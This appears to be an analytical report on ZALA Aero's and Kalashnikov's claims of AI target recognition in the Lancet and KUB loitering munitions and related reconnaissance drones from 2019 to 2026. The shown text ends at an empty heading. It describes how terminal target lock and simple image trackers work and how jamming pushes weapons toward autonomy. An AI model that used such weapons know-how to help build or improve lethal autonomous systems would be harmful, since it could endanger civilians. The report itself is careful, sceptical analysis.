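# ZALA Aero's claims of AI target recognition in its drones and munitions, 2019 to 2026

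## The companies, the weapons and what "target recognition" can mean

ZALA Aero is a Russian drone manufacturer based in Izhevsk. Its best-known product is the Lancet, a loitering munition, which is a drone that carries a warhead, flies over an area until it receives a target, and then crashes into it. Between 2019 and 2026, ZALA, its corporate partners and Russian officials made increasingly specific claims about what the company's drones can recognise on their own. Neither ZALA nor any outside tester appears to have published an error rate for any of these claimed abilities.

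### Who is speaking

Statements about ZALA's drones come from ZALA itself, Kalashnikov Concern and Rostec. Aleksandr Zakharov founded ZALA in 2003, and according to Rostec (2019) it became part of Kalashnikov, the maker of the AK-47, in January 2015. Rostec is the state corporation above Kalashnikov, with more than 700 organisations in arms and civilian industry. A claim about a drone may therefore come from the firm that designed it, the arms group that sells it or the head of Rostec, and the people making these claims don't necessarily know the same things about the software.

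ZALA's ownership in 2026 is hard to establish. In February 2018, Rostec (2018) put Kalashnikov's holding in ZALA at 51%. AFP's *Russia's Kalashnikov becomes majority private-owned* (2018) reports that Rostec had just cut its own holding in Kalashnikov from 51% to 25% plus one share, selling to Kalashnikov's general director and his company. Those holdings would give Rostec an indirect stake of about 13% in ZALA, much less than "state-owned" suggests.

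Most later descriptions still place ZALA within the Kalashnikov Group, though they differ on how closely the two are tied. Novichkov (2021), in *Army 2021*, called ZALA a subsidiary of Kalashnikov. TASS called it an "affiliate" in *Russian army begins to actively use ZALA drones* (2022) and "part of the Kalashnikov Group" in *Kalashnikov gunmaker working on new loitering munition* (May 2023). Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2024), also placed ZALA within Kalashnikov, as did the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch as late as June 2026, in *How Sanctions Loopholes Allow the Makers of the Italmas Drone to Keep Operating*.

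Other accounts put the Zakharov family in charge. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, calls Zakharov the owner. The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation*, which draws on hacked company emails and Russian tax data, describes a privately owned group in which the state holds a minority stake in one entity. That entity is probably CST LLC. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *JOINT STOCK COMPANY CONCERN KALASHNIKOV* puts Kalashnikov's stake in CST at 49% and lists CST as the manufacturer of the Lancet, the KUB and ZALA's reconnaissance drones.

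Family control seems better supported, because that claim includes a named company and a percentage, while "part of Kalashnikov" may be little more than a phrase left over from 2015. But it is not certain, because the 51% and the 49% may refer to different legal entities, and Russian authorities have closed public access to ownership data on several of the family's firms. There is also a holding company, JSC ZALA AERO, which dates from 2024. StateWatch found that it had assets of 23.2 billion rubles at the end of 2025, nearly all of them investments in other businesses.

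This matters most for the name KUB. Kalashnikov and ZALA together unveiled the original KUB, which ZALA had developed, in 2019. United24 Media's *Russia's New Tactical KUB-10ME Drone Raises Questions* reports that Kalashnikov introduced a KUB-2 of its own in December 2024. Rozouvan (2026), in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'*, attributes to Kalashnikov both the next model and the claim that it has an AI-supported homing seeker. Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, reported from Kuala Lumpur that the Lancet family is still presented at arms fairs as ZALA's. A KUB claim from 2026 is therefore Kalashnikov's claim about its own product, and it is weak evidence about the Lancet even if one factory turns out to make both.

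### The three drones

The original KUB measures 1,210 by 950 by 165 mm, carries a 3 kg payload, flies at 80 to 130 km/h and can stay in the air for half an hour. Rostec said that either someone enters the target's coordinates by hand or the target comes from an image that the drone's own guidance payload supplies. The second description is vague, and a fair part of the later argument about the KUB depends on how it is interpreted.

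ZALA presented the Lancet in June 2019. According to The Kyiv Independent, it carries 3 to 5 kg of explosives over 20 to 40 miles. Russian crews use it along the front against artillery, armour and parked aircraft. The Ukrainian Air Force counted around 7,000 of them by early November 2024. Export versions are called Izdeliye 51E and 52E. NACP wrote in 2024 that the drone can stay in the air tracking a target and then attacks after a command from the operator.

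The Z-16, which has no warhead, is the reconnaissance drone that finds targets for the Lancet. It also relays radio signals. ZALA lists the export model's take-off weight as 12 kg, its range as 50 km and its endurance as 3.5 hours. A Russian drone operator with the call sign Kettle told Миронов (2026), in *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, that the ZALA drone takes off, holds over the target and relays the link, and the Lancet then attacks. He said his crew had guided the Lancet practically to the ground. A Ukrainian soldier in the Kursk region told The Kyiv Independent that Lancets always work in tandem with ZALA drones.

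In this pairing, either aircraft could carry a recognition system. Software that marks a howitzer on a screen helps a person decide when it runs on the Z-16, but could, in principle, replace that person if it ran on the Lancet.

### Five functions under one phrase

"Target recognition" covers at least five things, and most of the confusion about ZALA comes from sliding between them.

Suppose a Z-16 is flying over a road. Detection means that its onboard software marks part of the image as probably a vehicle. Classification means that the software assigns the vehicle a type, such as armoured vehicle or truck. Operator confirmation means that a person looks at the screen and approves an attack on that particular vehicle. Target lock means that a Lancet sent to attack the vehicle keeps itself pointed at it all the way down. Autonomous target selection means that the weapon selects which object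 to attack, without anyone approving that object.

Developers usually use neural networks for detection and classification. In *Разбираем ZALA Арсенал*, a November 2026 blog post, Antipov describes the usual process. Developers train a network on a large number of labelled images. In flight, it searches each frame for regions that resemble the categories it has learned, classifies them, and matches their positions across frames to follow movement. He warns that the result depends on resolution, lighting, visibility and how closely the object resembles the training examples. A tank under a net with half its hull behind a tree is therefore hard to recognise.

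Antipov was writing about Arsenal, an onboard computing platform that ZALA had announced the day before for all its drones. Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026) reports the company's claim that Arsenal lets a drone search for, classify and track objects autonomously. A survey drone counting lorries on a motorway could do all of these things, so "autonomously" need not refer to the use of weapons. The announcement does not cover the decision to attack, and the practical advantage it describes is that the aircraft no longer has to send video to a ground station all the time.

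A statement from October 2026 comes much closer to that decision. Vadim Shevchuk, a ZALA representative, claimed in Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026) that the aircraft can classify a target as armour or a light wheeled vehicle and, if the operator has set such a task, strike autonomously. The task could be to hit one vehicle the operator has already pointed at, in which case the drone is only holding a lock, or to hit any armour in a given area, in which case the drone selects the target. Shevchuk's statement is consistent with both. His categories are also broad, since "light wheeled" would include both an army pickup and a farmer's.

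### Why "autonomous" and "AI" are separate claims

A weapon can stay locked on a target without a neural network. In a simple version, the operator puts a marker on a vehicle and the software stores the small square of pixels under it. In each new frame, the software compares that square with every nearby position by adding up the squared differences in brightness, and takes the position with the smallest total as the vehicle's new location. The autopilot then steers to bring that location to the centre of the picture. The software usually updates the stored square after each match, because the vehicle looks bigger as the drone approaches. This method doesn't identify the object being tracked, so it would work as well on a haystack as on a tank.

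Methods of this kind are old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that the American Tomahawk cruise missile had a system called DSMAC in the 1980s, which helped it navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the center's Gregory Allen gives the Javelin and Stinger missiles as examples of weapons that home in on a target. They process thermal images with algorithms that predate modern neural networks, and dozens of militaries have used such weapons for decades. A person picks the target, and the missile then homes in on it without further help.

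Allen's other example, by contrast, is a weapon that selects its own targets without modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, from the late 1980s, loiters for hours looking for radar emissions and attacks the source. A neural network that draws boxes on an operator's screen is AI, but it does not control the attack. Proof that a Lancet contains a neural network would therefore not settle whether it chooses its targets. Whether it contains one would also remain uncertain after seeing footage of a Lancet finishing a dive alone.

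The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system does not mention AI. The January 2023 version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from a person. The full text, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes such weapons even if an operator can override them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, and that no definition has international agreement. The US definition is still the clearest standard available, but it doesn't bind Russia and may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to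 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

A semi-autonomous weapon falls below the line and may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the Pentagon reads "groups", and a drone that looks for a particular formation of vehicles might qualify. An older version of the Department of Defense directive was firmer about lost communications. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact must not select and engage targets that no authorised person had chosen beforehand.

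In *Zala*, Балакирев relayed a company statement of June 2026 that a Lancet can complete its attack without a human if it loses its link. If a person had already chosen the vehicle, this is target lock, and the Lancet is semi-autonomous by the American test. It counts as autonomous only if it can go and find a different vehicle after losing the link.

### Five questions and a worked example

Each statement from 2019 onwards can go through the same five questions:

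1. Which product is it about?
2. Which function does it describe?
3. Under what conditions is the function supposed to work?
4. What performance did anyone measure?
5. Who approves the target?

Few statements answer all five questions. Shevchuk, for instance, names two functions and one condition, radio interference, but refers only to "the aircraft", and his answer on approval, given above, is ambiguous. The fourth question most often goes unanswered. Lenta.ru's *Результативность «смотрящего сквозь деревья» «Ланцета» объяснили* (2026) quotes ZALA's September 2026 statement that IRRA, the guidance and recognition system on recent Lancets, "confidently" identifies objects despite jamming and poor visibility. The statement includes no figure, which would be needed to answer the fourth question.

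A hypothetical case shows why. The numbers are invented and describe no ZALA product. A drone watches an area with 1,000 vehicles in it, of which 10 are military and 990 civilian. Its software correctly flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. On average that gives

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct alarms
- 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 false alarms

Slightly more than half of the vehicles the system flags are civilian, even though both error rates seem low. A single "accuracy" figure would not show this. The system classifies 989.6 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or about 99%, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 990 correctly.

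The mix of traffic matters as much as the software. With 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the same error rates give 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones. That may be closer to conditions on a road just behind the trenches, where few civilians still drive. Such a mix is unlikely far to the rear, but Shevchuk described a new ZALA loitering munition, the Karma, with a range of more than 200 km. A test result from the front line would not apply to a town at that distance, even with identical software.

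Operator confirmation can keep false alarms from becoming attacks. Suppose a person checks every alarm in the first case, rejects nine in ten of the false ones and passes all the real ones. About one civilian vehicle then remains on the list alongside the 9.5 military ones. If the weapon attacks everything it flags without confirmation, all 9.9 civilian vehicles remain.

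## 2019 to 2021: the first announcements of KUB, Lancet and AIVI

Between February and August 2019, Kalashnikov, ZALA and Rostec announced two weapons, and ZALA announced an AI camera system. None of the announcements mentioned both AI and a weapon.

### KUB, February 2019

The KUB was announced first, on 17 February, at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Rostec described the drone as one of Kalashnikov's "new intellectual weapons", which was the closest it came to a claim about AI. "Intellectual" is probably a literal translation of a Russian adjective that also means "smart", and *New Russian UCAS Precisely Hits Ground Targets*, the English text on Military.com, uses "smart weapon" instead. Neither Rostec's text nor Military.com's mentions neural networks or any kind of recognition.

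Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, said that the KUB delivers its charge regardless of terrain and "whether the target is concealed or not". This could be true of any drone that flies to set coordinates, since it doesn't need to see the target, so the statement doesn't necessarily mean that the KUB can see through camouflage. Such a drone will hit a howitzer under a net as accurately as one in the open, provided that someone else has located the howitzer and it hasn't moved. A KUB flying at 120 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 20 km, during which a lorry doing 30 km/h travels 5 km.

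The KUB would therefore need its other mode, which takes the target from an image, to hit moving targets. Rostec called this "the image from the guidance target load". In the Military.com version, target coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image". This could mean that a person picks the target from the image and the drone only has to reach it, or that software finds the target in the image.

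Gregory Allen of CSIS argues for the first reading. A Rostec executive had called the KUB a "domestic analogue" of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which looks nearly identical and whose operators select targets on a ground station from the drone's video. Allen also thinks it would be odd for Kalashnikov to promote the KUB heavily without mentioning AI targeting if the product had it. The company had talked openly about wanting a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks.

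The comparison with the Orbiter has a problem, though, because ZALA Aero's 2019 feature *ZALA Lancet drone* says that the Lancet has a television guidance channel "unlike" the KUB. If the first KUB sent no video back, nobody could have picked a target from its camera in flight. An operator might instead have taken the coordinates from another drone's pictures before launch, which would fit the Military.com wording, or loaded a picture for the KUB to match. ZALA may also have meant only that the KUB's video link was worse. None of these requires the KUB to choose its own target, so Allen's conclusion may well be right even if his analogy is wrong.

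Bodner (2019), reporting for Defense News, asked Kalashnikov how the KUB delivers its payload, but the company did not answer before publication. Russian media reports established that the drone blows itself up. Kalashnikov displayed a half-size model on its stand.

Rostec gave the drone's speed, endurance and payload but no hit rate, and said that it had been "successfully tested" and was ready for use. That claim was premature. Two and a half years later, in August 2021, Zakharov told Novichkov that the KUB had completed the main stage of its state tests, and that the military had proposed changes, including a version for ships. ZALA Aero advertised the naval KUB as having a longer range and being able to work in a swarm, but didn't explain how the drones would coordinate and made no claim about recognition. By then ZALA had been promoting an AI recognition system for two years, so the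 absence of such a claim for the KUB is reasonably good evidence that the KUB didn't have it. Journalists connected the system to the KUB only in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Lancet, June and July 2019

Kalashnikov's 25 June announcement of the Lancet, as carried in Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), describes a smart weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Taken literally, this means that the Lancet can detect and attack a target without human involvement, which is the strongest claim any of the three companies published about these products in 2019.

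Kalashnikov made much weaker claims in the rest of the announcement. It listed three targeting systems, which use coordinates, the camera ("optoelectronic") or both, but did not explain what the combined system does. A natural design would have the Lancet fly to the coordinates and then use its camera to correct its course over the last few hundred metres. "Autonomously finding" a target could mean only that, or it could mean searching an area for anything that looks like a tank. Kalashnikov did not name any classes of target or describe a method of recognising them.

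It did say that the Lancet transmits video so that someone can confirm the hit. According to Army Recognition, Kalashnikov's director general, Vladimir Dmitriyev, described a larger role for that person, saying that the TV guidance unit lets an operator control the munition even in the terminal stage of flight. He said the crew can also program it before launch. ZALA's feature credited the Lancet with "independent reconnaissance" and, a few paragraphs later, also promised that the operator would keep video contact until the moment of impact.

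These descriptions can all be true of one weapon, and Allen thinks they are. In his view, Kalashnikov was selling an autonomous weapon that a customer could also choose to fly by remote control. He adds that Russian forces in Syria used the Lancet in its remotely controlled mode. So by 2022 there was combat evidence of the steering that Dmitriyev described, but none of the weapon finding targets on its own.

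In July, TASS reported Zakharov's announcement that the factory trials were complete. The report, which Air Recognition (2019) republished, describes the Lancet as "capable of independently detecting the assigned target". The word "assigned" changes the claim a good deal, but it is ambiguous in the same way as Shevchuk's remark about a task set by the operator, since the assigned target could be one particular howitzer or any howitzer. The first reading is more natural, but the wording is not strong evidence for it, because the translated report does not present the phrase as a direct quotation, and "assigned" may be a TASS journalist's word rather than Zakharov's.

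English-language coverage dropped such qualifications almost at once. According to RT, Chemezov said that the Lancet was capable of "striking targets in the air, on land, and water". On 26 June, DroneDJ (2019) reported that it can "autonomously locate and destroy" targets in all three, apparently combining Chemezov's list with Kalashnikov's word "autonomously". DroneDJ also wrote that the Lancet needs no ground or sea infrastructure to help it locate its targets. Kalashnikov had said this about navigation, and a drone that can navigate without satellites can't necessarily recognise targets.

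Kalashnikov and ZALA gave the usual flight data. The larger Lancet-3 weighs 12 kg and flies for 40 minutes with a 3 kg payload, while the Lancet-1 weighs 5 kg and flies for 30 minutes with a 1 kg payload. Zakharov said the trials were over but did not say what they had tested, how many drones had flown or how many had hit. ZALA also relayed its developers' assurance that it is "virtually impossible" to intercept, destroy or hide from a Lancet, which seems exaggerated and is a reason to read the rest of the feature with caution.

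### AIVI, August 2019

ZALA announced AIVI, short for Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification, on 27 August 2019, the opening day of the MAKS air show near Moscow. This time the company explicitly claimed to use AI and described the system in some detail.

ZALA Aero's *NEW TECHNOLOGY BASED ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AIVI* (2019) describes a set of modular cameras that together cover everything below the aircraft. Onboard software analyses the video during the flight, detects objects and assigns each one a class or type, so the drone doesn't have to send large amounts of video to the ground. AIVI works alongside the drone's main camera, and ZALA says it reduces the operator's workload. In the terms used above, this is detection and classification. The description doesn't include locking on to an object or attacking it.

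ZALA gave four figures:

- 60 times the monitored area per flight
- more than 1,000 static and moving objects recognised at once
- a 360-degree view
- images of up to 100 megapixels, in the form of orthophotos (aerial pictures corrected to the geometry of a map)

The first of these is mostly about optics. A camera pointing straight down from height *h* with a viewing angle *θ* covers a strip of ground 2*h* tan(*θ*/2) wide. From 1,000 m, a zoom lens with a 2-degree view covers a strip about 35 m wide, while a set of cameras with a combined 90-degree view covers 2,000 m, or 57 times as much. These angles are illustrative, since ZALA published neither its own angles nor the baseline for its comparison, but they show that a drone could plausibly achieve a factor of 60 without recognising any objects.

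A wider view also captures less detail. Suppose one square 100-megapixel image, 10,000 pixels on each side, covers that 2,000 m strip. Each pixel then covers 20 cm of ground. A car takes up roughly 22 by 9 pixels, which may be enough to tell it from a lorry. A standing person, seen from above, is two or three pixels across. If the drone descends to 300 m, a person is about eight pixels across, but the strip narrows to 600 m. ZALA advertised AIVI for finding people in dense vegetation but didn't say from what height.

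The figure of 1,000 objects describes AIVI's capacity, and software could reach it while mislabelling half the objects it detected. To judge how well AIVI recognises objects, a buyer would need to know how many it misses and how many it mislabels at different heights, in different light and at different times of year. ZALA did not publish these figures, list the classes that AIVI can tell apart or describe the images it used to train the software.

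Training data matters particularly for military use because, as Allen points out, suitable images are much easier to get from commercial customers than from an enemy's army. A network trained on pictures of pipelines and logging roads may be very good at spotting an illegal dump, but it would not recognise camouflaged howitzers until somebody had collected and labelled many pictures of them.

The advertised uses were mostly civilian, including rescue at sea and on land and the detection of fires, unauthorised dumps, deforestation and oil spills. Allen writes that the Russian-language release never mentions military applications. That is nearly right, but the first item on ZALA's English list is "aerial reconnaissance". That item shares a line with rescue operations and the coordination of search teams, so it may only mean looking for lost people from the air. A TASS report from the show,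 carried by Air Recognition (2019), listed "air reconnaissance" separately. Another use on ZALA's list, detecting objects of a required type in towns and forests, would also be useful to an army. The company did not name any weapon or particular drone.

Two of ZALA's claims about AIVI's novelty are weak. A company representative told TASS that AIVI was the world's first system of its kind, and ZALA wrote on its own page that AIVI "has no analogues in the world". But the same TASS report says that AIVI has a panoramic view "unlike the existing similar systems". If similar systems existed, AIVI was at most the first to combine certain features, and ZALA offered no comparison to show even that.

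The other claim appears in ZALA Aero's undated *Keeping up with the times*, which says that "thanks to neural networks, AIVI continuously learns" to recognise the objects it encounters. Neural networks generally do not learn this way during use, because they learn from labelled images and nobody supplies labels in flight. If AIVI mistook a haystack for a truck, nothing on board would correct the error, and learning from its own guesses could reinforce it. ZALA more likely meant that its engineers collect footage, have people label it, and retrain the software between versions. If AIVI did change from flight to flight, the results of any accuracy test would start to go out of date as soon as the test ended.

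Copies from 2019 suggest that ZALA has changed its claims about AIVI little, if at all, although its page on the system, dated August 2019, has a modification date of 29 January 2024. The list of uses is essentially the same. The page has "more than 1000" objects where the press release reproduced by UAS Vision in 2019 has "up to 1000". This is probably a difference in translation, because the TASS report from the air show that year already had "more than 1,000". The claim about "hidden objects" does seem stronger now. In the 2019 release, ZALA promised to recognize them from directly above, and the page adds "even in dense vegetation". The page's picture is also in a folder from January 2024, so ZALA was probably moving old news to a new website.

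### Reconnaissance drones with onboard AI, 2021

ZALA next made claims about AI in particular aircraft, some more precise than others. In February 2021 it showed a vertical take-off drone at IDEX. GPS World reported that the drone's onboard computer, the ZX1, "uses artificial intelligence" to process full high-definition data, and TASS (2021) gave much the same description from the MAKS show in July. Neither outlet described the computer as recognising anything, and processing high-definition video doesn't require AI, since mobile phones of the time could do it with an ordinary video chip.

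ZALA made a more definite claim for the ZALA 421-16E5G, which it presented in mid-April 2021. This large reconnaissance drone has a wingspan of 4.64 m and a hybrid engine that keeps it in the air for more than 12 hours. It carries a thermal imager and a camera with 60-times zoom. Fedutinov reports in *ZALA Aero unveils hybrid engine UAV and GPS-independent UAS navigation system* that AI-based software on the drone's computer provides object recognition. ZALA said in its own announcement that detection and recognition take place in real time.

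Nikita Khamitov, ZALA's head of special projects, gave TASS a slightly different account. In Air Recognition's *Hybrid engine and artificial intelligence for Zala 421-16E5G UAV*, he describes a neural network on the drone that fully decodes the terrain below. "Upon the completion of a flight", he said, the company gets full information on the number of objects in the area, and the system can also determine changes in the terrain. A count that arrives after landing is useful for surveying a forest or an enemy depot but not much use for directing a strike at a moving column, though the network could detect objects during the flight and add them up at the end. Khamitov gave no error rate for the count and didn't say whether AIVI was the software behind it.

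He also credited the AI with "video navigation", which does not require the ability to recognise targets. The computer picks out points on the ground and builds a cloud of them, which the drone uses to find its way back if it loses satellite signals. Fedutinov reports that ZALA had tested its satellite-free navigation on another aircraft, a small multirotor.

Khamitov told TASS that serial production had begun and that there was already a customer, whom ZALA refused to name. That July, ZALA Aero advertised the same aircraft for the MAKS show in *The first Russian drone with a hybrid propulsion system*. It recommended the drone for the oil and gas sector and wrote that the first examples were already working at fuel and energy facilities, but did not mention object recognition. The unnamed customer could therefore have been an energy company, though Khamitov had also said that the drone could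 identify and locate mobile phones, a capability that a pipeline operator has little need for.

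## 2022 to 2024: how KUB came to be called an AI weapon, and what Lancet footage showed

On 12 March 2022, in the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a KUB came down in Kyiv's Podil district without exploding. Photographs of the wreck were the first known proof that Russia was using loitering munitions in the war. The War Zone's *Proof Of Russia Using Suicide Drones In Ukraine Emerges* described a weapon especially useful against fixed soft targets or targets of opportunity, and did not mention AI. The Aviationist (2022) gave much the same account of how Russia seemed to be using the KUB, and The National (2022) wrote that such drones "are designed to hit static targets". Within a week, other publications were describing the KUB as finding its targets with AI, based on two press releases from 2019.

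### How two announcements became one weapon

The belief that the KUB is an AI weapon probably began with the layout of a page in *Slippery Slope* (2021), a survey of arms makers by the Dutch peace organisation PAX that relies on sources from 2019. Its chapter on loitering munitions describes the Lancet and the KUB, and the next paragraph says that ZALA has developed AIVI, which can perform "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". PAX does not say that either weapon uses AIVI, but a reader could easily assume that the KUB does.

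Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, made that connection three days after the crash. In *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022), he cited PAX and wrote that the KUB can perform this "real-time recognition and classification" when soldiers give it an uploaded image. The PAX passage doesn't mention uploading an image, a detail that presumably comes from Kalashnikov's 2019 phrase about a "payload targeting image". Kallenborn had combined an ambiguous phrase about the KUB with a clear claim about AIVI, producing a more definite claim than any Kalashnikov had published about the KUB.

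The magazine WIRED brought the idea to a much larger audience later that week, with an article whose subtitle said the drone's maker "claims that it can identify targets using artificial intelligence". WIRED also warned that it was unclear whether the drone had operated this way in Ukraine. Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?*, which retells the WIRED story, quotes promotional material that credits the KUB with "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". This matches ZALA's August 2019 description of AIVI.

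Futurism kept some of that doubt, noting that it may be nearly impossible to tell whether a drone used AI or a pilot to reach its target. Neowin's *AI in warfare*, which relied on the British tabloid Daily Star, said the KUB needs no human operator. It also moved the AIVI quotation to "a demonstration of the device in 2019" and gave the drone's size as six feet, 50% more than its real wingspan.

According to Mimikama, a fact-checking site, Kalashnikov says that the KUB can attack on the basis of an uploaded image, so that operators could load a picture of a military vehicle and the drone would search for similar ones and attack them. In Fortune magazine, Kahn (2022), in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, attributed much the same ability to ZALA. Kalashnikov's announcement did not describe uploading a picture or searching for similar targets. In Kahn's account,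 unlike Neowin's, an operator still chooses to attack once the drone has found something, so only the KUB as Neowin described it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

Trade publications then presented the claim as a specification. Army Technology lists AIVI as part of the KUB. It says the system recognises "targets", where PAX had written "objects", and adds ZALA's claim that it covers 60 times the area per flight. Army Recognition's *Russian forces in Ukraine use drone with Artificial Intelligence technology*, from late 2022, has an almost identical sentence, including the phrase "real-time lethality and autonomy", so probably either the two share a source or one copied the other. The 60-times figure describes how much ground AIVI's cameras can survey, so it makes little sense for a munition that flies for half an hour and then detonates.

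Army Recognition also cited ZALA's 2019 information for the claim that Russian drones could identify equipment supplied by the United States and its allies. The AIVI announcement did not name any military equipment.

Even sceptics accepted claims about the KUB that the evidence did not establish. Peace News' *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* called ZALA's claims vague and "almost certainly exaggerated", but stated that the KUB can operate in an autonomous mode.

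### Allen's reply

Gregory Allen's rebuttal, which CSIS published in May 2022, addressed the two press releases. The one about AIVI never mentions the KUB and describes a product for industry and agriculture. The one about the KUB never mentions AI, and Allen read its phrase about an image as ordinary selection by an operator. The first point is the stronger objection to calling the KUB an AI weapon, because only the AIVI release claimed any AI.

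Allen's comparison of the KUB with the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which he took from a Rostec executive, is weaker. He described the Orbiter 1K as a drone whose operators pick its targets, but PAX, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says it can find, track and attack targets fully autonomously after launch and also has a mode with a human in the loop. The same executive compared the Lancet to Israel's Harop, which according to PAX attacks with a "man in the loop". If these comparisons were about autonomy, the KUB would be the more autonomous of the two Russian drones, the reverse of how Kalashnikov advertised them. The executive more likely meant that the drones look alike and do similar jobs.

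Allen also argued that Kalashnikov would have advertised AI targeting if the KUB had it. How much the company's silence proves depends on how likely it would be to stay silent about a real feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the KUB has AI targeting. A maker without the feature never claims it, and a maker with it keeps quiet one time in ten. After hearing no claim, the chance falls to

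0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

If wartime secrecy would keep half of such makers quiet, the chance falls only to about 11%.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Kalashnikov had been boasting about the KUB's use in Ukraine, and it had advertised the Lancet as "autonomously finding and hitting a target" before anyone had seen it do so, so it probably would have advertised AI in the KUB too. In December 2023 its president, Alan Lushnikov, promoted an improved KUB on Russian television as "in fact" a new product. The improvement Cranny-Evans reports in *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition* is a more powerful warhead. Lushnikov did describe the AI-supported seeker of the Kub-10ME to TASS in August 2026, according to Janes (2026), so war and secrecy did not stop the company from advertising AI in a weapon bound for the front.

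Allen allowed that the KUB might have received an upgrade before the invasion, though he doubted it. A later description supports his doubt. www1.ru (2025) relays Russian soldiers' account of a KUB made of plywood and fibreglass, with a 4 kg warhead and a range of 50 km, which flies according to preset parameters and has no camera, so it cannot recognise anything by sight. This was a later version, so it doesn't prove that the KUB in Kyiv had no camera, but it fits ZALA's remark in 2019 that the Lancet had a television channel "unlike" the KUB. The soldiers put the KUB's accuracy at almost 99%. Even if that is true, it measures how often the drone reaches the coordinates supplied to it, not whether it can recognise a target.

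Allen was much less dismissive of the Lancet, whose marketing he read as a real claim of autonomy. Nobody had yet confirmed that Russia was using it in Ukraine. He expected that once it arrived, jamming would make remote control unreliable and tempt Russia to switch on the autonomous functions, if they worked as advertised.

### The catalogue of NATO equipment

Allen quoted a story by the state news agency RIA Novosti as evidence of Russian intentions. An unnamed military source told the agency that reconnaissance and reconnaissance-strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of optical and infrared images of NATO equipment. A neural network would use the catalogue to identify vehicles automatically, even when they were partly hidden or visible for only a few seconds. The drone itself would then map enemy positions and send the map to a command post.

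This claim covers only detection and classification. Whoever reads the map still decides whether to attack. The passage does not name ZALA or any product, including the Lancet and the KUB. A ZALA reconnaissance drone would fit the description, but so would the Orlan-10, which another Russian company makes. The source was also talking about the future, and CNA's *AI and Autonomy In Russia Issue 37* (2022), a newsletter from an American research organisation, reported on 2 May that the military was "considering" the catalogue.

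Recognising a partly hidden vehicle is one of the hardest tasks in this field, and the source gave no error rate. Allen thought Russia had a better chance than before of gathering suitable training images, since NATO countries were sending their equipment to a battlefield where Russian drones could film it. Among the obstacles he saw were the flight of technical workers from Russia and a shortage of advanced chips. In February 2024, Russian developers publicised a network for spotting Leopard tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, but it came from a different company, Hardberry-Rusfactor. EurAsian Times' *From US Abrams To German Leopards* calls the network NAKA. The catalogue story is therefore evidence that the Russian military wanted this ability, but very weak evidence about ZALA.

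### The "target acquired" video

The first widely discussed footage of a Lancet with some form of automatic targeting shows an attack near Toretsk, in eastern Ukraine, about 9 km from the front line. The target was apparently an RM-70, a truck-mounted multiple rocket launcher. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* dates the strike to 18 October without giving a year, but it was almost certainly 2023. Russian state television showed a new ZALA munition, Izdeliye 53 ("Product 53"), in July 2023, and on 28 October the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, discussed Russian claims that it was being used in combat.

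Kremlin-linked Russian Telegram channels attributed the video to this new weapon, but the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express thought the drone was more likely a Lancet with two X-shaped sets of wings of equal length, perhaps a mass-produced one that had gained the ability through new software. That would matter more than a few prototypes of a new model, since ZALA could then add the same function to every Lancet with a suitable computer.

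At the start of the clip, the operator keeps the vehicle inside a large square frame. A green border then appears around the vehicle with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on it until the strike. So the operator found the vehicle, and the software then took over tracking it.

This is target lock, though the software may have done slightly more than the simple pixel-matching tracker described earlier, because it seems to have picked out the vehicle's outline within the frame. It could do that by separating a dark shape from a lighter background, without identifying the shape as a rocket launcher. Defence Blog reports no label identifying the type of vehicle, and concludes that the drone still relied on its operator.

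Footage of autonomous target selection would instead have to show the Lancet arriving over an area with no vehicle marked, finding one and beginning its attack without any input. Even the lack of input would be hard to establish from a video, since an operator's command to attack need not appear on the screen, and an editor can cut the moment when it is given. Russian channels also have little reason to publish failures, such as a Lancet locking on to a bush, so clips of successful strikes cannot show how often the lock fails.

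The lock is still valuable because a drone near the ground easily loses its radio link to jamming, or to a hill or row of trees in the way, and a Lancet that can hold its aim for the last few hundred metres no longer needs the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Russia's first use of machine vision on drones to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023 and describes it as a response to this problem. It adds that such drones "cannot independently distinguish targets". Allen's prediction that jamming would push Russia towards autonomy was thus partly right, but the 2023 technology automated the end of the attack and left the choice of target to a person.

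### The computer inside the Lancet

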